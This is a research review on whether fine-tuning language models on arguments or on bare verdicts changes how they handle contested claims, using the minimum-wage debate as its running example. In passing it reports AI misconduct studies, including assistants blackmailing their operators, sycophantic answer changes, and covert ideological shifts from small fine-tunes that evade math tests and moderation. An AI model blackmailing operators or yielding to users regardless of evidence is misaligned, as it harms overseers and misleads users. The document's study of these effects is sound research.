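# Training language models on arguments or on bare conclusions for contested claims

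## Conclusions, arguments and contested claims

Fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on a chosen set of texts. Developers use it to give a model a tone, a trade's vocabulary or a position on some question. To teach a position on a contested claim, they can use texts that state a verdict without reasons (bare-conclusion training) or texts that give the premises and reasoning for a verdict, with or without the verdict itself (argument training). Either method can produce a model that answers "yes" when asked about the claim. It is much less clear whether the two models would also agree on related questions or respond alike to a good objection.

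### What a model learns from fine-tuning

A language model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. A developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns higher probability to the words that come next. Fine-tuning continues this process on far less text. Each training example, or record, makes similar text more probable.

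That procedure doesn't specify which feature of a record the model should learn. For example, a record might show an assistant answering a question about tax with a confident argument for low rates. The model could predict this text better by treating low rates as good policy, by treating the assistant as a conservative, or by adopting a confident tone about everything. All three fit the record equally well, and they lead to different responses only on questions outside the training set.

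Developers mostly fine-tune in one of two formats. Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model to reproduce chosen example texts, usually chats in which a user's question is followed by the answer the developer wants. Synthetic document fine-tuning further trains a model on many model-written documents, such as articles, reports and textbook pages, that treat a claim as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives a typical recipe, in which a language model writes 10,000 news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentaries that take a single fact for granted, and another model is trained on them in one pass. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that how deeply models hold claims learned this way depends more on agreement among the documents and direct reinforcement of the claim than on realism or the standing of the supposed authors.

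The format of the training text also matters, separately from its content. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) converted documents about the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have into chats where a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled facts better and made up less than models trained on the chats, but the gap was small on open-ended questions. They hypothesize that pretraining has accustomed the model to absorbing facts from documents, whereas chats mostly teach it how to use what it already knows. A chat full of unfamiliar facts might teach the model that the facts are true, or that the assistant tends to invent things on this subject.

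Format and content are separate choices, though. A long document can assume that minimum wages destroy jobs without giving a reason, and a short chat answer can contain a complete argument. Experiments do not always vary format alone. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared training on liberal and conservative conversations with training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The conversations changed the model's behaviour on a later task, while the documents changed only its answers to closely related questions. But the topics also differed, so the format may not be the cause.

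Developers have practical reasons to care how they train models on contested claims. People ask language models about disputed questions every day, and Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, start from the premise that model outputs increasingly shape human decisions. Very little training is needed to change a model's answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned either right or left. The answers were dry, factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation screening. The resulting models shifted in the same direction as their training answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Their scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a company that tested only mathematics would have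 missed the shift.

Arguments may teach models better than bare conclusions do. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples in which an assistant reasons about why it should behave well reduced misconduct far more than examples that only showed the good behaviour. But one form of that misconduct was blackmailing the system's operators, which hardly anyone thinks an AI should do. The effect of training on arguments is harder to predict when people disagree about the right answer.

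### Contested claims

A contested claim is one that informed people disagree about and that has no agreed answer key, whether the dispute is about facts, values or both. In arithmetic, by contrast, anyone who follows the rules will find that 17 times 24 is 408, so a developer can grade thousands of such answers automatically and check the working line by line.

Public disagreement doesn't make a claim contested unless informed people disagree. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models produce fallacious rhetoric, sorts 80 claims into the factually true, the consensus opinion, the genuinely contested and the factually false. Many people dispute that humans are causing global warming, but the benchmark classes this claim as factually true, alongside one about the depth of Lake Baikal. Someone has to judge who counts as informed, and that judgement can also be disputed.

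In some disputes, people read the evidence differently and so disagree about what happened or what would happen. In others, they disagree about values. Even if everyone accepted that a certain wage rise would put 2% of low-paid workers out of a job and give the rest a raise, they could still disagree about whether to go ahead. Many policy questions involve both kinds of disagreement, and it can be hard to tell how much of each is present.

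Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (first published in 1953), judged that disinterested citizens differ over economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. He used minimum-wage law as an example, arguing that both sides want workers to earn a living wage but disagree about whether a legal minimum delivers it, so better economics should narrow the dispute. The Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage* also opposes minimum wages but calls this forecast far too optimistic, because decades of research have only given each side more studies to cite. Even a single estimate can serve both sides, since a 2.7 percent fall in California's fast-food employment sounds small but the equivalent 18,000 lost jobs sounds large.

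The Kent A. Clark Center polled a panel of prominent economists separately on the factual and policy questions about a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour. Asked whether it would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34 percent agreed, 32 percent disagreed and 24 percent were uncertain. Asked whether the costs were small enough, relative to the benefits, to make the rise desirable, 47 percent agreed and 11 percent disagreed, so some panellists who would not rule out job losses still favoured the policy. One of them, Austan Goolsbee, said the second answer "depends what your social welfare function looks like", that is, on how one weighs some people's gains against other people's losses.

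### The minimum-wage example

A convenient running example is the claim that *a large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment*. The claim is empirical, since it contains no "should", but people's values strongly influence what they think of it. Each side can also make its argument in a short paragraph.

A recent test came in April 2024, when California raised the minimum wage for large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that after two years employment was about 3.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used overlapping data and found that the law raised wages by about 7 percent and had an employment effect near zero. He reports the effect as an elasticity, the percentage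 change in employment for each 1 percent change in wages. A conventional comparison with other places gives −0.19, or a fall in employment of about 1.3 percent for a 7 percent raise. When he reweights the comparison group to match California's earlier path, the elasticity shrinks to −0.04, or a fall of about 0.3 percent. The estimates evidently depend a good deal on what would have happened in California without the law, which nobody can observe.

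Reviews of the wider literature do not settle the question either. Economist David Neumark's *Employment effects of minimum wages*, published by IZA World of Labor, reports that 28 of the 33 studies he and a co-author judged most credible pointed to job losses, with stronger evidence among the least skilled. *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours higher minimums, finds a median employment effect of essentially zero across studies of broad groups of low-wage workers. The reviews differ over which workers to consider, and Neumark also objects to averaging across studies of unequal quality. He calls the question "still contested" and warns that past, smaller rises may be a poor guide to very large ones. However, *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2024) examines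 a large rise, the seven-year climb to $15, and finds substantial pay growth in fast food without job losses.

The training records below show several possible ways to answer a user who has asked whether a large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment.

> *Bare conclusion*: Yes. A large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment.

> *Argument from a competitive labour market*: Employers keep a job going when the work brings in at least as much as it costs. A large rise in the minimum wage makes some jobs cost more than they bring in. Employers then buy machines, or hire fewer and more experienced people. They also raise prices, so customers buy less and the business needs fewer staff. The least skilled workers are affected most because their work brought in little more than it cost. So a large rise reduces low-skilled employment.

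> *Argument from employer wage-setting power*: Many low-paid workers cannot easily change employer, which gives employers some control over wages. To attract one more worker, such an employer must raise pay for existing staff as well as the new hire, so it hires fewer people than it otherwise would. Under a legal minimum, everyone already earns the floor, so the next worker costs no more than that. Better pay also means fewer people quit. A large rise in the minimum wage therefore need not reduce low-skilled employment, and may increase it.

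> *Two-sided*: Some economists argue that a high minimum wage makes certain workers cost more than they bring in, so employers cut those jobs. Others argue that employers of low-paid workers hold down wages and hiring, and that a minimum wage can correct this. Estimates of how California's $20 fast-food minimum affected employment include a fall of about 3.5 percent and almost no change. The effect may depend largely on how high the minimum is compared with local wages and how easily workers can move.

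A bare conclusion for the other side would differ only in its verdict. Deleting the last sentence of either argument record leaves the argument without a verdict, so the model would have to supply one itself.

The arguments include conditions that the bare conclusion leaves out. Wage-setting power is plausible in a town with one big employer and less so in a city with hundreds. Even in the town, a minimum wage above what a worker brings in will reduce employment under either theory. The competitive argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A model that had absorbed this reasoning could answer differently for the town and the city, whereas a record containing only the conclusion gives no basis for distinguishing them. Experiments are needed to determine whether models absorb the reasoning from records that include the arguments or only learn to recite it.

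Most sentences in a two-sided record report what somebody argues or estimates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) points out that people may dispute whether a contested claim is true, or even whether it can be true or false, but that a statement of the form "A asserts x" has a definite truth value. Parts of a two-sided record can therefore be checked as right or wrong. This does not make the record neutral, since its writer still decides whom to include and how much space to give them.

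A fair comparison needs records that match in everything except the feature under study. To achieve this, Graham and colleagues generated the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each question together, so that they would differ only in the intended stance or tone. For example, on the best tax base, one answer focuses on the economic cost of taxing capital, another on the concentration of wealth, and the third on balancing efficiency against equity. Matching a bare conclusion with an argument is harder, if only because the argument is several times as long.

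### Four outcomes to judge

Two models that both answer "yes" to the minimum-wage question can still differ in the following ways.

| Outcome | Meaning | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | How far the lesson carries over to topics, formats and tasks unlike the training records | "Draft a two-year staffing forecast for a hotel chain whose state is about to raise its minimum wage by a third." |
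| Robustness to counterargument | Whether the model keeps its verdict against a weak objection and revises it for a strong one | "On one estimate, California's $20 minimum cost almost no fast-food jobs. Doesn't that prove you wrong?" |
| Calibration | Agreement between the model's stated or measured confidence and the share of its answers that are right | "How likely is it, in percent, that a rise from $16 to $20 would leave fewer low-skilled people in work after two years?" |
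| Consistency | Agreement among the model's answers when wording, order or logically related questions change | "If the state cancelled a large planned rise, would more low-skilled people have jobs?" |

Calibration is hard to measure on contested claims because it is defined by right answers, and these claims have no agreed answers. One substitute is to measure hedging. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) counts hedging phrases and treats a model as overconfident if it states contested claims without any hedge more than a third of the time. This test would catch a model that answers every such question with a flat "yes", but a model could pass by adding "some argue" to everything. Using expert opinion as the answer key is also difficult, partly because experts' answers depend so much on how the question is phrased. According to Bloomberg figures reproduced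 by FEE, a free-market advocacy group, 26 percent of leading economists agreed in 2015 that a $15 minimum wage would "substantially" lower employment. In a later poll, 45 percent agreed that it would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states.

Consistency is easier to measure, since it requires only that the model's answers fit together. Gupta and colleagues built 115,000 pairs of prompts from the controversial sections of Wikipedia articles, with each pair framing the two sides of a public debate, and scored whether a model expressed the same underlying view both times. A model can score high even if its view is badly wrong or it keeps that view regardless of the evidence, so a consistency test needs a robustness test beside it. In a robustness test, a model that changes its answer after the California objection may be responding to the estimate, or may only be agreeing because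 the user holds that view, which researchers call sycophancy. Repeating the test with an objection that contains no evidence would help distinguish these two explanations.

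## Ways of putting an argument into training data

A training record for a contested claim can contain a verdict, an argument, or both in either order, and each format trains the model to predict something different. For example, the question might be whether a large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment. A verdict-only record contains just the answer "Yes". An argument-first record presents reasons involving labour costs, machines and hiring, followed by "Yes". A verdict-first record puts "Yes" before the same reasons. An argument-only record contains the reasons without a verdict.

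The format at test time is a separate choice from the format used in training. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) distinguishes three formats, in which a trained model answers directly, writes a rationale (an explanation attached to an answer) before answering, or answers first and explains afterwards. A developer may train in one format while users ask in another, and a fair test has to allow for this difference.

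### The loss for each format

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of the answer, the training procedure computes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The sum of these values is the loss, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Using natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with probability ½ adds 0.69. In the notation used here, x is the question, r is the argument, y is the verdict, and the upright bar (|) means "given".

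> *Verdict only*: −log p(y | x)

> *Argument, then verdict*: −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

> *Verdict, then argument*: −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

A record with no verdict has only the loss −log p(r | x). The argument's loss is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from everything before it, as *HEAL* (2026) sets out for reasoning and answers in general. The verdict-first loss contains the verdict-only loss and adds the argument's loss. The argument-first loss doesn't contain −log p(y | x), so the model is trained on verdicts only when they follow an argument.

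Suppose the argument is 200 tokens long and the verdict is one token. The verdict is then about 0.5 percent of the tokens, and its share of the loss can be even smaller. If the argument tokens have an average loss of 1.5 nats each, the argument contributes 300 nats, while the verdict contributes 0.69 for a model that starts out undecided. When the record puts the argument first, the verdict is usually obvious by the time the model reaches it. If the model gives it a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.01 nats, about one part in 30,000 of the total, so almost all the training goes into reproducing the argument.

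A model can still learn verdicts well when they make up only a small share of the tokens that count towards the loss. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe and then give a one-sentence reason. The verdict was one of about 37 tokens that counted towards the loss, yet accuracy was 82.7 percent, compared with 78.7 percent when the model was trained on verdicts alone. Developers can also give the verdict more weight. One method in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales* trains on the answer and the rationale as separate targets and adds their losses. If each loss is averaged over its own tokens, a one-word verdict counts as much as the entire argument.

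At test time nobody hands the model an argument, so an argument-first model has to write its own. Its chance of giving a verdict is then an average over all the arguments it might write:

> p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Each user sees only one sampled answer. If a model opens with labour costs 60 percent of the time and with employers' wage-setting power the other 40 percent, and always reaches the conclusion its opening supports, it will answer "Yes" to 60 percent of users and "No" to the rest. Every answer will read as if the matter were settled.

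There is some evidence that argument-first models depend on what they write. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after distillation (training a smaller model on a larger model's output). The test interrupted the model at successive points and measured the probability it gave to its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, that probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. The lowest probability during the reasoning averaged 0.69 in the original and 0.49 in the distilled model, so the distilled model was not simply choosing an answer and then justifying it.

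Models trained to give the verdict first don't depend on the reasons in this way, because they write the verdict before the reasons. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models on commonsense multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, GPT-2 scored 63.1 percent with answers alone, 67.2 with rationales before the answer and 70.9 with rationales after it. Scrambling the word order of the rationales cut the rationale-first score to 34.6 percent but the answer-first score only to 69.6.

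This supports verdict-first training as a way to get verdicts right, but weakens the idea that it teaches reasoning. If nonsense in the right vocabulary works nearly as well as an argument, the model may be learning which words go together. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words linking question and answer worked as well as the full rationale. A model trained this way on the minimum wage might learn to associate it with machines and job losses without being able to follow the argument connecting them.

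### A disease-prediction experiment

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of the formats. They trained models to predict from a person's health history whether the person would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. Their data covered 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 later received such a diagnosis. A typical history contained about 18 of 1,167 possible items, and a single item was rarely decisive.

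Su and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 write the rationales. They gave it each history with the correct label and told it to explain the label using only evidence in the record. They then built three kinds of training example: the label alone, a free-form paragraph followed by the label, and three numbered steps followed by the label. They combined each kind with three training-set sizes, four learning rates (which control how far each update moves the weights), two base models and seven ways of generating the output. That makes 504 configurations but only 72 separately trained models, because the output settings apply after training.

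The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen future patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Models trained on labels alone averaged 0.734, against 0.604 for those trained with a free-form rationale before the label and 0.592 for those with a stepwise rationale before it. The best rationale-first configuration reached 0.698, below the label-only median of 0.755. The gap widened with more data. Going from about 1,500 to 15,300 training records raised the label-only average from 0.707 to 0.771, but raised the free-form average by only 0.030 and the stepwise average by almost nothing.

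The best free-form model produced 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the best label-only model, often because it treated smoking, high weight or weak cognitive scores as sufficient evidence. Medical errors in the rationales are an unlikely cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record, and the average ratings ran from 7.00 to 8.67, which Su and colleagues regard as high. However, a medically sound explanation can still be a poor predictor. Diabetes and high blood pressure, for example, raise the risk of dementia, but many of the controls had them too.

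Rationales in the same style did seem to help when they appeared in the prompt. Su and colleagues gave models without any dementia training five worked examples, each with a history, an explanation and a probability. Average ROC-AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.552 with no examples and 0.563 when the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning. They take this as evidence that the rationales carry useful information, but they did not test the same five examples without the explanations, so the histories and probabilities may account for much of the improvement.

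The most informative test changed only the order. Su and colleagues moved the label in front of the same free-form paragraph and trained again, with these ROC-AUC results:

| Base model | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Putting the label first undid the damage on both models. It is less clear whether this order beats labels alone, because Qwen3-8B did slightly better with labels alone (0.516 against 0.505) on a second measure that gives more weight to false alarms.

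Some of the rationale-first deficit may also come from how a written argument affects the score. Su and colleagues measure risk by how strongly the model prefers "1" to "0" when it writes the label. That preference is probably extreme after a paragraph arguing for dementia, so people with quite different risks could get nearly the same score. A smaller check on heart disease and stroke, using one base model and one training run, fits this explanation. The label-only model again ranked people better, 0.669 to 0.632, but at a fixed cut-off it caught only 2.9 percent of future patients, while the rationale-trained model caught 12.3 percent.

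### Rationales written to fit the answer

GPT-5.4 had the right answer before it wrote each rationale, which makes these post-hoc rationales. They create a problem in argument-first training. Because the argument was written to fit the answer, the model can predict the verdict from the argument without using the evidence in the question, so it gets very little practice at weighing that evidence. At test time there is no known answer to write towards, so the model argues for whichever side its opening sentences happen to favour and then takes its verdict from that argument. Verdict-first training avoids this mismatch because the model judges the case before explaining the judgement, which is the order in which GPT-5.4 worked.

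Su and colleagues favour this explanation, but they didn't train on any rationales written without seeing the label, so their experiment can't separate the effect of post-hoc writing from the effect of putting a rationale first. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of post-hoc writing in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems without seeing the answers, then write solutions to the same problems with the correct answer in the prompt and an instruction to arrive at it. They kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and trained one copy of the model on each set.

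On a test of competition mathematics, the copy trained on solutions written blind scored 95.1 percent, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on post-hoc solutions scored 78.9 percent. The gap was wider on olympiad problems, at 71.7 percent against 44.4 percent. Because the post-hoc solutions were shorter, Lee and colleagues also trained a copy on blind solutions cut to the same length, and it still scored 95.0 percent on the first test.

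The harm came mainly from writing towards a known answer rather than from seeing it. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive a result first, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and under more neutral instructions it was about one point. Solutions written towards a known answer tended to state it early and then argue towards it. Among the solutions that did this most clearly, deleting the one line where the answer first appeared recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost.

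Arguments for contested claims will usually be post-hoc in this sense. A developer picks the verdict and asks a person or a model to argue for it, and a competent writer can do this for either side of the minimum-wage question. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues could discard solutions with wrong final answers, but even that didn't catch the problem. Contested claims have no agreed answer to filter by. The disease task also resembles a contested claim because each case depends on many weak considerations, several of which are present whatever the outcome.

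The disease data differ in two important ways from training data on a contested claim such as the minimum wage. Everyone in the disease data either did or did not receive a diagnosis, so a lower score means worse predictions. On the minimum wage, the label would be the developer's chosen verdict, so a lower score would mean that the model departs from the developer's view, which may or may not be a mistake. The training data would also be far more repetitive. Su and colleagues showed their models thousands of different people, whereas a developer teaching one contested claim shows the same verdict in different words. A model can memorise "Yes" from any format that contains it, so poor weighing of evidence would show up only on related claims, or on particular cases such as a town with a single big employer.

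Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, but they had trained those models on mathematics. Their result shows only that the damage didn't spread to multiple-choice questions, not that training on yes-or-no verdicts about contested claims is safe. Su and colleagues trained directly on a two-way choice and found a large loss.

Training on rationales has given mixed results on tasks that call for judgement. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) trained a model to spot harm that depends on how an image and its text combine. Adding rationales cut the score on one dataset from 74.2 to 38.3 and raised it on another from 60.4 to 61.9. Judging by its failures, the model seemed to have learned a template for writing rationales. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested four models on the fairly subjective question of whether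 an image is persuasive. For all four, training with reasons worked as well as or better than training on bare answers. These results don't give a firm basis for predicting whether training on arguments would help or hurt for contested claims.

### A fair comparison

A model trained on verdicts with arguments might do better than one trained on verdicts alone, for example by giving sensible answers about towns that weren't in its training data. The improvement could come from the reasoning in the arguments, but also from their extra length, the facts they mention, the quality of the writing or its argumentative style. Existing comparisons often leave several of these explanations open. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), for example, uses a main recipe that shows each rationale twice and adds 2,400 label-only records, while its label-only control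 uses 8,000 records, so the two recipes differ in the amount of training as well as in content.

Six groups of records, or arms, would separate most of the explanations.

| Arm | What the minimum-wage records contain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | "Yes" | Baseline |
| Verdicts with arguments | "Yes", with a 200-token argument from labour costs | The method under test |
| Extra verdicts, matched for tokens | "Yes" to many more phrasings of the question, until the token counts are equal | Removes length as an explanation |
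| Verdicts with mismatched arguments | "Yes", with a 200-token argument about something else | Removes length, text quality and style |
| Arguments alone | The labour-cost argument with its conclusion deleted | Shows what the added information does without a verdict |
| Both sides plus a verdict | A 100-token argument for each side, then "Yes" | Shows whether the argument has to be one-sided |

Matching the argument and bare-conclusion datasets by token count is awkward because a 200-token argument is as long as a great many one-word verdicts. A model trained on "Yes" that often may become unusually resistant to changing its answer. Varying the questions would help. A version with equal numbers of records would also be worth running, because the datasets can't match in both token count and how often the verdict appears.

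Alderete and colleagues ran the closest published version of the mismatched arm, using their safe-or-unsafe labels. Training on verdicts alone gave 78.7 percent accuracy, and adding one fixed sentence, as long as an average reason, gave 78.2. Reasons borrowed at random from other prompts gave 80.3, and reasons borrowed from prompts with the same label gave 81.1, against 82.7 for each prompt's own reason. So reasons about a different prompt kept roughly 40 percent of the gain, or 60 percent if they came from a prompt with the same label. The fixed sentence was a poor control for length. The model learned it within a few hundred steps, after which it added almost nothing to the loss, so mismatched arguments have to vary from record to record.

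For contested claims, the argument also has to be politically unrelated to the claim. An argument against rent control would be a bad choice for the minimum-wage experiment because it might teach a general distrust of market regulation, much as the slant in Graham and colleagues' economics answers spread to other topics. An argument about who painted a disputed painting would be safer.

The arguments-alone condition doesn't fully separate the effects of facts and reasoning, since an argument supplies both. It would help to add a condition that lists the same facts without the connecting steps, and another that scrambles the words, as Wadhwa and colleagues did. If a scrambled argument worked as well as a coherent one, it would be hard to claim that the model had learned the argument.

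Several other choices could tilt the result:

- **Verdict direction.** Some models should learn "Yes" and others "No", each with suitable arguments, in case the base model already leans one way.
- **Order.** The arms that pair a verdict with an argument need both an argument-first and a verdict-first version, given how much order mattered in the disease experiment.
- **Authorship.** Arguments written towards an assigned verdict should be compared with arguments whose writer was free to reach either verdict. Keeping only those that happened to reach the chosen one would imitate Lee and colleagues' blind condition, though here the selection would be for agreement and not for correctness.
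- **Learning rate.** Alderete and colleagues' verdict-only model scored 1.67 points higher when they halved its learning rate. They didn't retrain the model with reasons at that rate, so part of their 4-point gain may reflect a badly tuned baseline.
- **Test format.** Every model should answer both directly and after writing an argument. Models trained on bare answers may not cooperate with the second request. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, one such model skipped the requested rationale 86.4 percent of the time and another 13.4 percent.

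### The nearest published experiments

No published experiment appears to have run this set of arms on contested claims. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, come closest in subject matter. They trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents, to predict that person's or party's answers to new policy questions. This avoids the problem of having no answer key, because the right answer is whatever the person or party actually replied.

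Berdoz and colleagues had a larger model write arguments for both sides of each question in the Swiss and American data, then used these to train their models to give an argument followed by an answer. They trained some of the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when the argument it generated led to the person's real answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, this extra stage raised the score from 63.4 to 66.9 on the Swiss data and lowered it from 42.8 to 40.7 on the American data. But they didn't include supervised fine-tuning on bare answers in their comparison, so the experiment can't show what the arguments contributed. Because a model made up the arguments, they may also have had little to do with why a respondent held the view.

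Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did include a verdict-only arm in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. They trained models on moral judgements alone, and on judgements preceded by a moral category such as fairness, by a rule of thumb, or by both. On one dataset, all three additions roughly doubled the score for word overlap with the reference judgement, from 0.23 to 0.46. On another, the category raised the score from 0.07 to 0.31, but the rule of thumb alone lowered it slightly, to 0.06. The rule of thumb is more like an argument than the category is, so these results don't clearly favour arguments. The study also didn't control for length, and some of its cases are barely contested, such as whether a person who crashes into someone's car should pay for the repairs.

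Cohen and Hope (2026), in *MUSE*, extracted human authors' reasons from scientific papers and had language models rewrite them. They then trained models to propose solutions to research problems, either directly or after stating a rationale. Such problems have no single right answer, which makes them somewhat like contested claims. With Qwen3-32B, another language model acting as judge preferred the rationale-trained version on 63 percent of problems and the solution-only version on 21 percent. With a second base model, the rationales made no significant difference, and neither model did better than it had before this training. Kutasov and colleagues also compared examples with and without reasons, but their comparison concerns conduct that hardly anyone defends.

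*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) had most of what a direct test needs. It added reasoning to the training answers of three narrowly trained models, including one trained on insecure computer code. Their answers to repeated questions became more consistent, but remained much less consistent than the original model's. The paper also measured Graham and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning economics models, but didn't add reasoning to their training answers. Those answers already give reasons for the position they take, so an easy first step would be to strip them down to bare verdicts and retrain the models.

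## Rationale training and process supervision where answers can be checked

Most of the evidence that models learn more from reasons than from bare answers comes from tasks with an answer key, such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers use the key to count how many answers each model gets right, and often to decide which rationales to keep in the training data. Contested claims have no answer key for scoring models or selecting rationales.

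### Explanations written by people

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each already labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers saw the pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a reason. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the reason given is that holding a stick means using one's hands. Because the workers knew the label before they wrote, the explanations are all post-hoc rationales.

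Explanations looked promising because they are harder than labels to get right by a shortcut. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, so a model can guess many labels without comparing the sentences. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair labelled 66 of 100 test pairs correctly, but a similar network given the same input produced only about 7 correct explanations.

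However, training on the explanations didn't make the labels more accurate. Over five training runs, a network trained on labels alone averaged 84.01 percent accuracy and one trained on both labels and explanations averaged 83.96. Only 35 percent of the explanations that came with a correct label were correct. When Camburu and colleagues made the network explain first and choose a label from its explanation, label accuracy fell to about 81.6 percent, while the share of correct explanations rose to 50 or 64 percent depending on the design.

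The explanations barely helped on unfamiliar data either. Accuracy on two other collections of sentence pairs rose from 53.27 to 53.54 percent and from 57.00 to 57.16 percent. On the second collection, under 2 percent of the explanations for correct labels were right, and most were nonsense or off topic. These were small networks by today's standards, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. But they show that a model's ability to label can transfer to new material when its ability to explain does not, and an experiment on contested claims would miss this if it tested only verdicts.

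### Rationales that a model writes for itself

Human explanations are expensive, so Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own and used the answer key to choose among them. The method (short for Self-Taught Reasoner) starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. It then runs in a loop:

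1. Show the model the worked examples and a question, and let it write a rationale followed by an answer. Do this for every question.
2. Keep each rationale whose answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the correct answer, and delete the hint so that the record looks like an unaided solution.
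4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the rationales kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. Return to step 1 with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without step 3, the model would learn nothing from the questions it can't yet answer, and progress would eventually stop.

The loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training signal is

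> ∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here J is the expected total reward, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ are the rationale and answer the model writes. E averages over all the rationales and answers the model might write. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when wrong, so rationales that end in a wrong answer have no effect, but a rationale that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as much as a good one.

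Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Trained on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense multiple choice | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

On the commonsense questions, GPT-J trained this way nearly matched the 73.0 percent scored by a model 30 times its size trained only on answers. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for training only on answers.

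The gain from hints seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that training a model on solutions written to reach a known answer damages it. But hinted rationales covered only 8.5 percent of the commonsense training questions, and GPT-J had solved most of the others without help. GPT-J could also gain much more from hard questions than Lee and colleagues' model, which already scored about 95 percent.

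A bigger difficulty is that the filter can't recognise bad reasoning. Suppose a share s of the model's rationales are well reasoned and reach the right answer, and the rest reach it by luck with probability c. The well-reasoned share of the rationales that survive the filter is then

> s / (s + (1 − s)c)

If half of the rationales are well reasoned and the answer is a large number that luck would rarely produce, nearly all the rationales kept for reaching the correct answer will be well reasoned. That share falls to 83 percent with five options (c = 0.2) and 67 percent with a yes-or-no question (c = 0.5). Zelikman and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as a weakness of the method for this reason, and call filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem. Some rationales for correct commonsense answers just asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. When more varied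 rationales were sampled, more of them reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

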